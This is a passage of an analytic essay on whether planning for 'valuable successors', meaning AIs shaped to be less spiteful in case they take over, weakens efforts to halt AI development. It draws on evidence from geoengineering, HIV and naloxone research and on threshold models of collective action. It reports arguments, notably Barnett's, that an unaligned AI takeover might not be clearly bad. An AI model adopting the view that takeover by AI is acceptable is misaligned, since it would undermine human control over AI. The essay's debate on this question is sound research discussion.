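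This is a good reply for the kind of successor Christiano had in mind, because he set aside what would happen to people on Earth. It is weaker for the proposal that an AI should leave humanity a small utopia, which would be insurance in the ordinary sense and could reassure selfish people.

Critics also say that impartial people are common in AI development. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that many people in the field lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, this view could favour giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest.

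He thinks utilitarians at AI companies could be dangerous without wanting extinction. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge of AI. Some utilitarians might see this as a terrible loss of future wellbeing and release AIs that share their values, accepting a risk that everyone dies.

His evidence that such people are common is weak. It includes a shared house and marriages that link senior people at Anthropic to founders of effective altruism, but these ties are poor evidence of what any of them would risk. He also cites the personal guesses of Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally better than humans, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive.

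Even if Critch is right, fallback planning cannot affect most of the people he counts. Someone who already thinks the universe would be better if AI replaced us has a W above S and would build with or without a plan. Moral hazard arises only among people who value successors impartially but currently expect a takeover to produce little of value, and nobody has counted how many such people there are.

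Impartial people also have an unusually strong reason to wait. If nearly all value lies in the far future, a pause of a few decades that ends in safe AI loses almost none of it, so S might be 0.999. The tolerated risk then doubles from 0.1% if W is 0 to 0.2% if W is 0.5, but a developer who will accept only a 0.2% risk is still cautious. The tolerated risk is much higher if W is close to 1, or if the halt is permanent, because S is then much lower for someone who wants to fill space with happy minds.

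### Barnett's argument about unaligned AI and pausing

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett argues that W could be that high for a utilitarian. He starts from the point that utilitarians care whether beings have good lives or get what they want, not whether those beings share human preferences. Alignment would matter a great deal to utilitarians if aligned AIs were more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious, or to want to create other conscious beings. Barnett finds only weak reasons to believe either.

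Barnett notes that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice, it may be common among sophisticated minds. Most theories of consciousness also do not require biology. An AI with a pointless goal might still enjoy achieving it, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

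Barnett points out that few humans are total utilitarians. Most people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds, and they tend to choose small, rich families over large, poorer ones. AIs trained on human writing would pick up human moral ideas, but perhaps not all of these preferences, so they might be more utilitarian than we are. He concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral on this view, and that the value of delaying AI is unclear.

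He reaches other conclusions from other moral views. If what matters is the survival of the human species, delay is clearly worthwhile whenever the risk of extinction is more than negligible. If what matters is people alive now, he thinks delay is probably harmful when the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three, because AI could make them much richer and let them live much longer. He draws here on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the acceptable risk is far lower if extra wealth soon stops adding much to people's lives, unless AI also saves lives on a large scale.

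In a later online exchange, Barnett supposed that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and that advanced AI could otherwise have prevented the roughly 68 million deaths that occur each year. The pause would then result in about 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, while reducing the risk by one percentage point. His opponent expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. Over ten years, that would save more lives than the pause lost, even if AI could have prevented every death.

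Barnett finds the utilitarian view and the view centred on people alive now the most convincing, and he generally supports useful alignment work but not campaigns for a pause. This looks like the effect that critics of fallback planning fear, but his case can't show how much a high W weakens support for a pause, because he has several reasons for his position. He thinks delay has large downsides, which lowers S. He also thinks a violent takeover is unlikely, and in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead. One of his readers provided more direct evidence, commenting that they had been moving from AI safety to animal welfare partly because misaligned AI was not clearly bad. This is only one person, and the move was sensible if Barnett is right about W.

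### Replies to Barnett

One commenter answered with a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity would give your values a weight of one in a thousand, while an unaligned AI whose values are a fresh draw from the million would give them one in a million on average. Barnett replied that each new human generation is also something of a fresh draw. The commenter thought future people would have much more in common with us than AIs would, and that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pain, pleasure and empathy, which AIs might lack. Barnett thinks the wish to create good experiences is simple enough for many kinds of mind to arrive at.

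Another commenter disagreed with Barnett, arguing that most value will come from people or AIs who set out to create good lives, because minds designed for that purpose could contain far more value than minds that happen to be running an economy. The amount of value would then depend on who tries to create such lives and what they would consider good after long reflection. The commenter guessed that ordinary human control would achieve 5% to 20% of what they would ideally want, and unaligned AI 1% to 5%. Pairing the two optimistic guesses, and the two pessimistic ones, makes unaligned AI worth 20% to 25% as much as human control. With S at 0.8 in the developer's rule, even this critic's figures raise the tolerated risk from 20% to between 25% and 27%.

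Part of the disagreement was about the word "unaligned". Barnett meant the AIs that companies would build by default, which would still be docile and easy to live with, like employees who don't share all of their employer's aims. A commenter replied that this sounded like fairly successful alignment. In the later exchange, another participant expected AIs that would take over by force to be among the less worthy successors. If so, Barnett's argument supports a high W only for AIs that never take control, and a developer would be wrong to use that W to judge a takeover.

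Others argued that uncertainty is a reason to wait because, as Christiano had said, aligned AI would leave people free to change their minds. Barnett objected that this argument treats human judgement as the one worth preserving, and that people alive today will die during the wait. The second objection has force for someone who cares mainly about those people, but much less for a total utilitarian, who would weigh their deaths against the entire future.

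### Giving up one's own retreat

If having a way to retreat weakens people's resolve, critics may want to remove that option. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that an army can strengthen its position by burning the bridge behind it, because the enemy then knows the army will have to fight. People who want a halt could likewise commit themselves to winning one by refusing to plan for failure.

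Burning a bridge behind you works if the enemy sees it burn and can still withdraw. A company or government would probably not notice that a few researchers had declined to study spite. Those researchers also do not decide whether to build the AI. An executive who thinks a takeover might go well will still think so if the researchers stop planning for one, and may become more confident if nobody is testing that belief.

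Giving up the option to retreat backfires when the other side does the same. If two countries have each publicly committed to winning the AI race whatever happens, neither can easily back down, even if both would prefer to. Giving up that option also backfires when the effort it was meant to strengthen fails. In the starting case, giving up fallback planning lowers the risk a developer will tolerate by about half a percentage point, but it also lowers the chance that a takeover produces a valuable successor from 15% to 10%. Because the chance of a halt is only 10%, that lower chance of a valuable successor matters in the other 90% of cases.

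## What research on other fallback plans has found

Nobody has measured whether planning for valuable successors lowers the chance of a halt. But people have made the same objection to fallback plans for a warming climate, HIV, drug overdoses and nuclear war, and researchers have tested it in several of these cases. How far a result applies to AI depends on who makes the decision the fallback might weaken, whether people can recover from a failure, and whether the fallback protects the decision-maker.

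### Solar geoengineering and public opinion

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, usually by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so most of its supporters want it in addition to emission cuts. Critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions.

Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this with real money. They gave 658 people in Germany a text about climate change, and 211 of them also read about how aerosol injection (spraying particles into the atmosphere) would work and its risks and benefits. Everyone then had €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each offset cost €1 and cancelled 50 kg of carbon dioxide. People who had read about aerosol injection bought 4.59 offsets on average.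 Those who had read only about climate change bought 4.00 if they had the shorter text and 4.22 if they had the longer one.

Differences of this size could easily be chance. The researchers found a significant rise, of about 0.8 offsets, only after adjusting for factors such as how effective people thought offsets were and how strongly they felt obliged to help. They asked about these after people had read the texts, so the texts may have changed the answers, in which case adjusting for them can bias the result. They also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for going too fast. It is therefore doubtful that the news made people do more. There is much stronger evidence that it didn't make them do a lot less, because the raw averages and their margins of error fit anything from about 0.1 fewer offsets to 1.3 more.

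A fallback might make people try harder partly by alarming them. When Merk et al. asked participants directly, 42% said that learning about geoengineering had made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so alarm can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think many participants disliked geoengineering and wanted to keep it from becoming necessary.

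*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reports a larger, preregistered survey. Researchers showed 2,509 Americans a text about geoengineering, a text about cutting emissions, both, or neither, and then asked about eight climate policies, such as a carbon tax and an international treaty. No text had a detectable effect on average support. People who read both texts were 0.053 standard deviations more supportive than people who read neither (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The reported p-value of 0.099 implies that the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.01 and a rise of 0.12. People who read about geoengineering also became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts.

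Other experiments did find the harm that critics expect. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that a very optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that people wouldn't have to do much more, lowered Americans' support for cutting emissions, among conservatives and everyone else. A more moderate description had no such effect. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, surveyed 984 American adults about a different fallback, taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Learning about some ways of doing this lowered support for emission cuts by making climate change seem less threatening, which is the mechanism that critics of AI fallback planning have in mind.

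Survey answers don't commit people to anything, and reading one paragraph is little exposure compared with years of public debate. Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) describes a more natural test, in which researchers put different climate posts on Facebook and counted likes and newsletter sign-ups. Mentioning geoengineering made no difference unless the message was extreme.

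Most people in these studies were hearing about a fallback for the first time, as most voters would be if valuable successors became news. Voters also have less reason to take comfort in a valuable successor than in geoengineering, which would at least give them cooler summers. Given these results, a sober account of fallback planning is unlikely to reduce public support for a halt by much. The studies are much weaker evidence about how AI safety researchers would react, because none of them sampled a comparable group.

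### Geoengineering in laboratory games

Games with real payoffs can show how people respond when someone else controls the fallback. For *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) ran such a game with 120 American students. They played in groups of three, and each group faced a coming disaster. In each round, every player had 100 units of money and could invest some in protecting the group, which stood for cutting emissions. After five rounds, some players also got a free second chance to reduce the damage if the group had invested too little.

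The two groups of players began by investing almost the same amount, 47.7 and 48.1 units. In the later rounds, players without the second chance invested 32.6 units on average, while players with it invested 41.0, about a quarter more. Investment fell in both groups, as it usually does in such games, so the fallback slowed the decline but did not raise investment above its starting level.

Players probably invested more at the beginning because they feared what the others would do. Whoever wanted the most geoengineering set the level for the whole group, and groups ended up with about 25% more than was best for them. Investing more early could prevent some of that excess. Similarly, one reckless developer could decide for everyone which AI takes over, and people who dread that developer's choice have more reason to want a halt. But the students knew exactly what geoengineering would do, and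 they played for about $21 each. They also had a second stage left to play, whereas people killed in an AI takeover would have no future.

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Having the option generally still raised investment in emission cuts. But people invested significantly less in cuts as geoengineering became more effective and more certain, and those who stood to gain most from it tended to reduce their investment.

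This fits Raimi and colleagues' result, although one experiment changed the technology and the other changed only how it was described. People may try harder if a poor fallback frightens them and relax if the fallback is good. Fallback planning for AI is currently a poor fallback, and even its proponents call it a last resort. Its halt cost could grow if the research started to succeed, or if people merely believed it had, but only real success would also raise the break-even halt cost.

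In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had different people choose the fallback and work on prevention. Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and would lose them all in a disaster unless together they paid 160 tokens to prevent it. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could switch on geoengineering for free. Geoengineering had a 10% to 90% chance of averting the disaster by itself and could do no harm. The citizens learned whether it was on but not how likely it was to work.

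The citizens paid the same amount either way. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of working, 99% of policymakers used it, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%. The rest gave up a free chance of rescue, seemingly because they expected citizens to pay less if they used it. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the range of probabilities from half the citizens and added groups who heard nothing about geoengineering. Those who heard about it paid only a tiny amount less.

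People who want to discourage AI fallback planning could be making the same mistake as the policymakers. The comparison is a bit unfair to the critics, because geoengineering in the game costs nothing, whereas AI fallback planning takes up the time of people who could be campaigning for a halt. The game's payoffs also favour paying. If each citizen pays 40 tokens, everyone keeps 60 for certain, but if nobody pays and geoengineering works half the time, they keep 50 on average. Only a citizen who overrated geoengineering would stop paying, so the game tests for wishful thinking, not whether people cut back when the fallback is good enough to make that sensible. The later experiment by Cherry and colleagues suggests that they do.

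### Negotiators and governments

SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, a review of the research on geoengineering, finds little evidence of the effect among the public, but concludes that it is unclear whether geoengineering would weaken actual efforts to cut emissions. In an online discussion of *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Olaf Corry, who studies the politics of climate engineering, doubted that public opinion decides whether governments and companies cut emissions. He thought it a huge leap to dismiss the worry about moral hazard on such evidence.

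People close to the decision are more worried than studies of the public would suggest. *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry et al., 2024) surveyed delegates to two United Nations climate summits. About 46% expected that putting geoengineering on the agenda would make the world less likely to meet its emission targets. Among delegates who opposed using it even in a climate emergency, 68% said one reason was that it would crowd out emission cuts. The survey had 871 respondents, only 4.4% of the people who could be reached, and those with strong views may have been the most likely to answer.

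The delegates were also guessing. They could be wrong to expect others to slacken, as the policymakers in the game were, or they could be right because they know their colleagues and have seen governments take any excuse to delay. The survey doesn't show which is true. The difference matters a lot for AI, because a halt would depend more on a small number of officials and company heads than on the average voter.

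There are a few historical cases, but they are hard to interpret. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, point to Britain. In 2009 the Royal Society, the country's national academy of sciences, gave the government a report on geoengineering that recommended £100 million of research. The government funded three projects on reflecting sunlight and let them lapse in 2014. British emissions fell by more than 30% in the dozen years after the report, and in 2019 Britain became the first major economy with a legally binding net-zero target. Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that nobody knows what Britain would have done if it had never heard of geoengineering.

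Bodansky and Parker also describe how research can end a false hope. In 1988 two scientists proposed feeding iron to the ocean so that algae would grow, absorb carbon dioxide and sink. Opponents said that even harmless tests would distract people from cutting emissions. More than a dozen field experiments went ahead, and they cast so much doubt on the idea that policymakers turned to other ways of removing carbon. Bodansky and Parker argue that without the tests, a desperate government might have fertilized the ocean with iron on a huge scale.

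Work on AI dispositions could have the same sobering effect. If researchers tried to train spite out of models and it kept coming back, a developer who had been counting on a kindly successor would have to reconsider. But the ocean experiments tested iron in the ocean itself, while nobody can test an AI under a real loss of control. Success in the laboratory could therefore reassure developers while giving them little evidence of how an AI would behave after a real loss of control.

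Companies may also use a fallback as an excuse without believing in it. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner and Merk call the crowding out of emission cuts "clearly real" and expect vested interests to use geoengineering as another excuse to do too little, but they still think researchers should study geoengineering. An AI company would have the same motive to exploit a promising fallback, but today it has better excuses, such as competition with China.

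### The taboo on adapting to climate change

Climate campaigners once objected to adaptation much as critics now object to AI fallback planning. Adaptation means living with a warmer climate, for instance by building sea walls or planting drought-tolerant crops. Al Gore, soon to be US vice president, wrote in 1992 that faith in our ability to adapt was a kind of laziness. Many campaigners thought talking about sea walls would lead governments to believe they could keep burning coal.

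Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) attacked this attitude in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*. They argued that past emissions had already committed the world to some warming, so people would need to adapt however fast emissions fell. Storms and floods were also becoming more costly for reasons that had little to do with emissions, such as the growing number of people living on coasts. And poor countries, which had done least to cause the problem, were asking for help with adaptation. Gore later said he had been wrong not to see the need for both adaptation and emissions cuts.

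Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) found no sign in their experiments, reported in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, that reading about adaptation lowers support for cutting emissions. But SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out that nobody can know whether governments' current attention to adaptation has slowed their emission cuts, because there is no world without adaptation to compare with ours.

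Support for emission cuts did not collapse after climate campaigners gave up their taboo on adaptation, which should reassure fallback planners somewhat. While the taboo lasted, each year without preparation left people more exposed to floods and droughts. Starting late on shaping AI dispositions could be worse, because there may be no time to begin once control is lost.

The best argument for climate adaptation is that people need sea walls even if emissions stop tomorrow. But this argument doesn't apply to planning for an AI takeover, because nobody needs such a plan if a permanent halt to AI development succeeds. Climate adaptation also differs in that sea walls protect the voters who pay for them, and a country that builds them too low can raise them after the first flood.

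### Backup plans and personal effort

In all the studies described so far, people learned about a fallback that others would provide. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, asked people to think of their own. Participants unscrambled sentences, and those who did well enough earned a reward such as a free snack. Before starting, some had to think of other ways to get free food that day in case they failed. These people unscrambled fewer sentences. In further experiments, the researchers found that this was partly because people with a backup plan wanted the reward less.

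This is the clearest experimental support for the critics. The same people made the fallback plan and the effort, as when one safety researcher works on both preventing a takeover and preparing for it, so the effect did not depend on insurance companies or vested interests. If that researcher came to care less about prevention, a survey of voters would not detect it.

The sentence-puzzle experiments differ greatly from the AI case, though. Free food elsewhere on campus is a nearly perfect substitute for a free snack, but for a planner who expects to die in the takeover, a valuable successor is a much less adequate substitute for preventing it. The experiments also tested effort over minutes, on a goal that depended only on that effort, whereas one researcher's work only slightly affects whether governments agree to a halt.

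Shin has suggested that people put off making a backup plan until they have done all they can for the main goal. That is good advice for someone applying for jobs, but people planning for AI successors can't follow it, because an AI's traits are fixed during training, before anyone knows whether control will be lost.

### HIV drugs and naloxone

Medicine has better data because doctors can count infections and deaths. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Some doctors worried that people on PrEP would stop using condoms and undo the benefit.

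In the PROUD trial, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 544 men in England who have sex with men to start PrEP immediately or wait a year, with about half in each group. The men knew which group they were in, so those on PrEP could change their behaviour in response to being protected. Three men on PrEP caught HIV, compared with 20 of those who had to wait, a reduction of 86% after adjusting for length of follow-up. Other sexually transmitted infections were about as common in both groups, although some men on PrEP did seem to take more risks.

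Later evidence suggests that change is real. Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues (2018) combined studies in which men knew they were taking PrEP, and found that most of the studies reported an increase in sex without condoms. The odds of rectal chlamydia rose by 59%. The odds of any sexually transmitted infection rose by 24%, though the margin of error just included no change. However, men on PrEP are tested more often, and the extra tests find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed.

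PrEP is therefore well worth having even though people do take more risks when they use it. Showing that fallback planning makes some people less careful would not be enough to reject it. But the argument for PrEP depends on the drug being extremely effective at preventing HIV, and nothing suggests that work on AI dispositions would prevent 86% of bad takeovers. A man who takes more risks on PrEP also bears the risk of HIV himself, whereas a developer's extra risk falls on everybody.

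The evidence on naloxone, a drug that revives people who have overdosed on opioids such as heroin, is more disputed. In the 2010s many American states passed laws that made it easier to get. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) compared places before and after these laws took effect. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts. Opioid-related deaths did not fall overall, and in the Midwest they rose by 14%. Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that some people used opioids more dangerously because naloxone was available.

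Critics of the study doubted that it had isolated the effect of naloxone. Fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, was spreading through the Midwest during the same years. The existence of a law also doesn't measure how much naloxone reached drug users. Emergency visits can rise because the drug works, since people who would otherwise have died are revived and often go to hospital. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) separated the laws by type and found that laws letting pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority reduced fatal overdoses by about a third after a few years. Weaker laws had no clear effect.

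Anyone trying to measure directly how much fallback planning reduces support for a halt would face the same difficulties. If support fell while fallback planning grew, the cause might be a change of president or a year without accidents. More people might talk about life after a loss of control because they are more afraid of it, just as emergency visits can rise because more people survive.

### The doctors who refused to plan for war casualties

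In 1980 the US Defense Department began asking civilian hospitals to promise a total of 50,000 beds for soldiers wounded in a future war overseas. The scheme, called the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System, was officially for a large conventional war. But the department expected casualties to arrive faster than in any earlier war, and many doctors thought that fighting on such a scale would soon turn nuclear. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which campaigned against nuclear weapons, urged hospitals to stay out, and doctors at several refused to take part.

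They argued that the beds would be useless in a nuclear war. Physicians from the group had estimated in 1962 that an attack on Boston would leave about 1,700 injured people for each doctor still able to work. They also argued that a hospital that joined would tacitly approve planning for nuclear war and make such a war seem survivable.

These arguments are consistent only if other people overrated what medicine could do, since beds that everyone knew were useless could hardly have made a war look survivable. Doctors were well placed to correct that mistake by refusing, because the public trusted them on medical questions. Critics who say both that AI fallback planning won't work and that it makes a takeover look acceptable must likewise assume that others overrate it. That assumption is plausible, since few officials could judge whether a method for removing spite from an AI would last.

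Jay Bisgard, a physician at the Defense Department, replied in 1982 that doctors have a duty to care for casualties. His side had a good point, because a conventional war was also possible, and the refusal would then have left wounded soldiers with fewer beds. Other hospitals did join. In 1984 the government created the National Disaster Medical System, which kept the idea of pledged beds but covered earthquakes and other civilian disasters as well as war.

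Nobody can tell whether the refusal made nuclear war less likely, because the doctors were a small part of a large movement against nuclear weapons, and American and Soviet leaders had many other reasons to avoid a war. The case is still a good analogy for AI in several ways. Governments would have made the decision, the failure could have been final, and the fallback would have done little for the people who chose to fight. The main difference is that the Defense Department needed the hospitals, so their refusal was public and had a practical effect, which a refusal by fallback planners would not have.

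### How closely the cases fit

In most of the cases closest to AI, nobody could measure the effect of having a fallback. Where researchers could measure it, the person choosing was usually partly protected by the fallback and could recover from a failure.

| Case | Effect on efforts to prevent failure | Who decides | Can people recover from failure? | Does the fallback protect the person deciding? | Fit with AI |
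|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the public about solar geoengineering | None on average in most studies; a fall after very optimistic descriptions | Voters, indirectly | Partly | Yes | Fair for voters, poor for safety researchers |
| Geoengineering in laboratory games | Higher or unchanged; lower as the fallback improves | Small groups of players | Yes, only money is lost | Yes | Fair as a test of incentives |
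| Geoengineering in government policy | Unknown; 46% of surveyed delegates expect harm | Governments | Partly | Partly | Close on who decides |
| Adaptation to climate change | None found in experiments; unknown for policy | Voters and governments | Partly | Yes | Weak, because people need adaptation anyway |
| Backup plans for a personal goal | Lower | The planner | Yes | Yes | Fair for researchers who do both jobs |
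| HIV pre-exposure drugs | Less condom use, but far fewer HIV infections | The patient | HIV is treatable but not curable | Yes | Weak |
| Wider access to naloxone | Disputed | The drug user | No, if the overdose is fatal | Yes | Weak |
| Hospital beds for war casualties | Unknown | Governments | Perhaps not | Hardly | Closest, but with no measured effect |

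## Defeatism: how preparing for failure could make it likelier

The doctors who stayed out of the hospital scheme feared that pledging beds would make nuclear war look survivable. The defeatism objection is that a fallback plan can do harm even if nobody finds it comforting, because people who still think a takeover would be terrible can come to expect fewer others to help prevent it.

### From one planner to a smaller movement

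Suppose a respected safety researcher starts working on how to make AIs less spiteful in case they take over. Her colleagues know she has thought hard about a halt, and they infer that she no longer expects one. Each colleague then expects fewer people to press governments for a halt. People who campaign risk losing their jobs or their reputation for good sense, and they may think the risk is worth taking only if many others campaign too. Some who would have joined therefore stay out, and others notice and do the same.

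Research on social movements supports the middle of this chain. According to *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009), one reason people join a cause or abstain is that they judge its likely success by how many others take part.

The first inference is less reliable, because it depends on how much more common planning is among people who have given up. Suppose half of safety researchers have given up on a halt. If 30% of them plan for successors and 10% of the others do, a researcher who plans has a 75% chance of having given up. If the rates are 12% and 10%, the chance is about 55%, so her colleagues learn almost nothing beyond the 50% they started with.

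The rates could be close, since planning doesn't require much pessimism. In the break-even calculation, planning could be worthwhile even for someone who thought a halt was as likely as not. But colleagues may assume that anyone with real hope of a halt would spend her time campaigning for it, and so conclude that someone who plans has no such hope. That conclusion discourages them from campaigning whether or not it is correct.

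### Granovetter's hundred people

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how one person's hesitation can stop a whole movement. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

He imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join just one rioter, so the riot ends there. The replacement raises the average threshold only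 from 49.50 to 49.51.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who are acting at time t. The share acting one step later is:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The movement stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd this happens almost at once, because 1% of people are acting and only 1% have a threshold of 1% or lower.

The defeatism charge fits this model. Suppose 100 researchers are deciding whether to sign a public call for a halt. One of them would sign once a single colleague had, but she hears that someone she admires is preparing for a takeover and decides to wait for a second signature. The call ends up with one name instead of 100, although the other 99 researchers are as willing to sign as before.

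Granovetter chose these numbers to make a point, and a movement this fragile would probably fail even without fallback planners. He calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random from a city with the same spread of thresholds, 37% of them would have nobody willing to start. Another 14% would have one person willing to start and nobody with a threshold of 1. So just over half of the crowds would produce no more than one rioter.

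Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in what individuals do makes such movements less sensitive to small changes in who belongs to the group. Many people in real movements are impulsive. If even one person in the second crowd joins the first rioter on impulse, two people are acting, so both people with threshold 2 join and the riot spreads to everyone.

Small changes can matter a lot when a movement is near a tipping point. Granovetter found that when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people end up rioting if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly 100 if it is just over. Far from that value, a slight change makes little difference. Planning therefore lowers the overall chance of a halt by roughly the chance that it tips the movement, multiplied by how far the chance of a halt falls if it does. Nobody knows whether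 the chance of tipping is closer to 5% or 10%. If tipping the movement lowers the chance of a halt by 40 points, a 5% chance of tipping means an overall reduction of 2 points, just under the starting case's limit of 2.4. A 10% chance means a reduction of 4 points, and planning does more harm than good.

A planner can influence friends more than strangers. Granovetter supposes that people give their friends twice the weight of strangers. Someone with a threshold of 50% would stay out if 48 of the 100 people in a crowd had joined in and she knew none of them. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends and 15 of those friends are among the 48, it looks to her as if 52.5% have joined, so she joins too. AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other, so an admired colleague who seems to have given up could discourage people who would ignore a stranger.

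One field experiment found the reverse of what the critics expect. In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) recruited 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities two weeks before a climate protest. They gave some participants information that changed how many others they expected to take part, and later asked participants whether they had gone. Expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher lowered the average person's chance of going by 0.67 percentage points. People seem to have stayed at home when they thought enough others would go. If campaigners for a halt respond the same way, hearing that others have given up would make them more likely to take part.

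However, that result is more likely for a protest in a big city, where attending is safe and one marcher more or less hardly matters. An engineer thinking of publicly criticising her employer has much more reason to want others to join her.

### Where a halt resembles the model

The model fits best where speaking up gets safer as more people do it. This is true of employees at AI companies deciding whether to sign an open letter, and of politicians who would support a ban if it didn't make them look eccentric. These people are also the most likely to know what respected safety researchers are working on.

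The general public fits less well because few people have heard of fallback planning, and they can learn what others think from polls. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative one. Wanting more regulation falls far short of wanting a halt, but these figures suggest that people aren't held back by a lack of concern. Granovetter thought threshold models were especially useful in such cases, where most people favour an action but nobody takes it.

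Companies and governments have thresholds too. Anthropic's condition for pausing, for example, is that its rivals pause at the same time. If every company will stop only after another has, none has a threshold of 0 and the movement never begins, whatever fallback planners do. An agreement that everyone can verify avoids this problem because each party can promise to stop on condition that the others do. Granovetter's rioters can't do this because they decide one after another, without an agreement. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore be more like a bargain than a riot, and it would depend far more on what the two governments believe about each other than on what they believe about a few researchers.

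Still, governments need enough domestic support to bargain, and stopping may get harder with time. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how people could come to depend on AI in the economy, the military and daily life, which would make the immediate drawbacks of restraint more obvious. In Granovetter's terms, everyone's threshold would go up. The paper recommends that a restraint regime ideally let people keep using the AI systems they already have, which would reduce those drawbacks. Such a rule could easily change more minds than doing or avoiding research on spite would.

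### People who call superintelligence inevitable

Some of the people building superintelligence are among those who say most plainly that nobody can stop it. The lab employee who told Teslo that it was too late spoke casually, and she thought he sounded resigned. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier but had already learned that this attitude was not unusual there.

Mowshowitz quotes a later remark by Teslo about a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI. She said some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. These people have high thresholds, but they might welcome a halt that somebody else began, and they keep working because they believe nobody will begin one. Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who thinks organisations end up speeding up the arrival of advanced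 AI whatever their original goal was.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also complains that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and provoked a backlash.

In the same essay, Amodei calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He can consistently believe that powerful AI is inevitable but disaster isn't. But if believing that doom is inevitable makes it more likely, then believing that powerful AI is inevitable should make its arrival more likely too, because people are less likely to campaign against something they think is certain to happen. As a chief executive, Amodei also reaches far more people than a researcher studying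 successors does.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is more suspicious. He calls the warnings of people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are racing to build what they say could destroy us, "politics masked as predictions". He thinks these warnings make the builders look like indispensable guardians and distract from harms AI is already causing. The builders may well benefit from this, but people can sincerely believe things that suit them, and Teslo thinks the people she met are sincere. Who is right hardly matters to the defeatism objection, because a sincere prediction discourages people at least as much as a cynical one.

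AI companies already say that AI can't be stopped, which makes it harder to judge how much fallback planning would lower the chance of a halt. Planning might add little to the discouragement these companies have already spread, or it might add a lot, because people expect a company to call its product unstoppable but would take more notice if the company's critics seemed to agree.

### "Death with Dignity"

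Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" (1 April 2022) is the best-known case of a prominent safety researcher announcing that he expected to fail. It shows how people react when someone they respect gives up hope, although it isn't fallback planning, because he didn't propose to make the AIs that take over any better.

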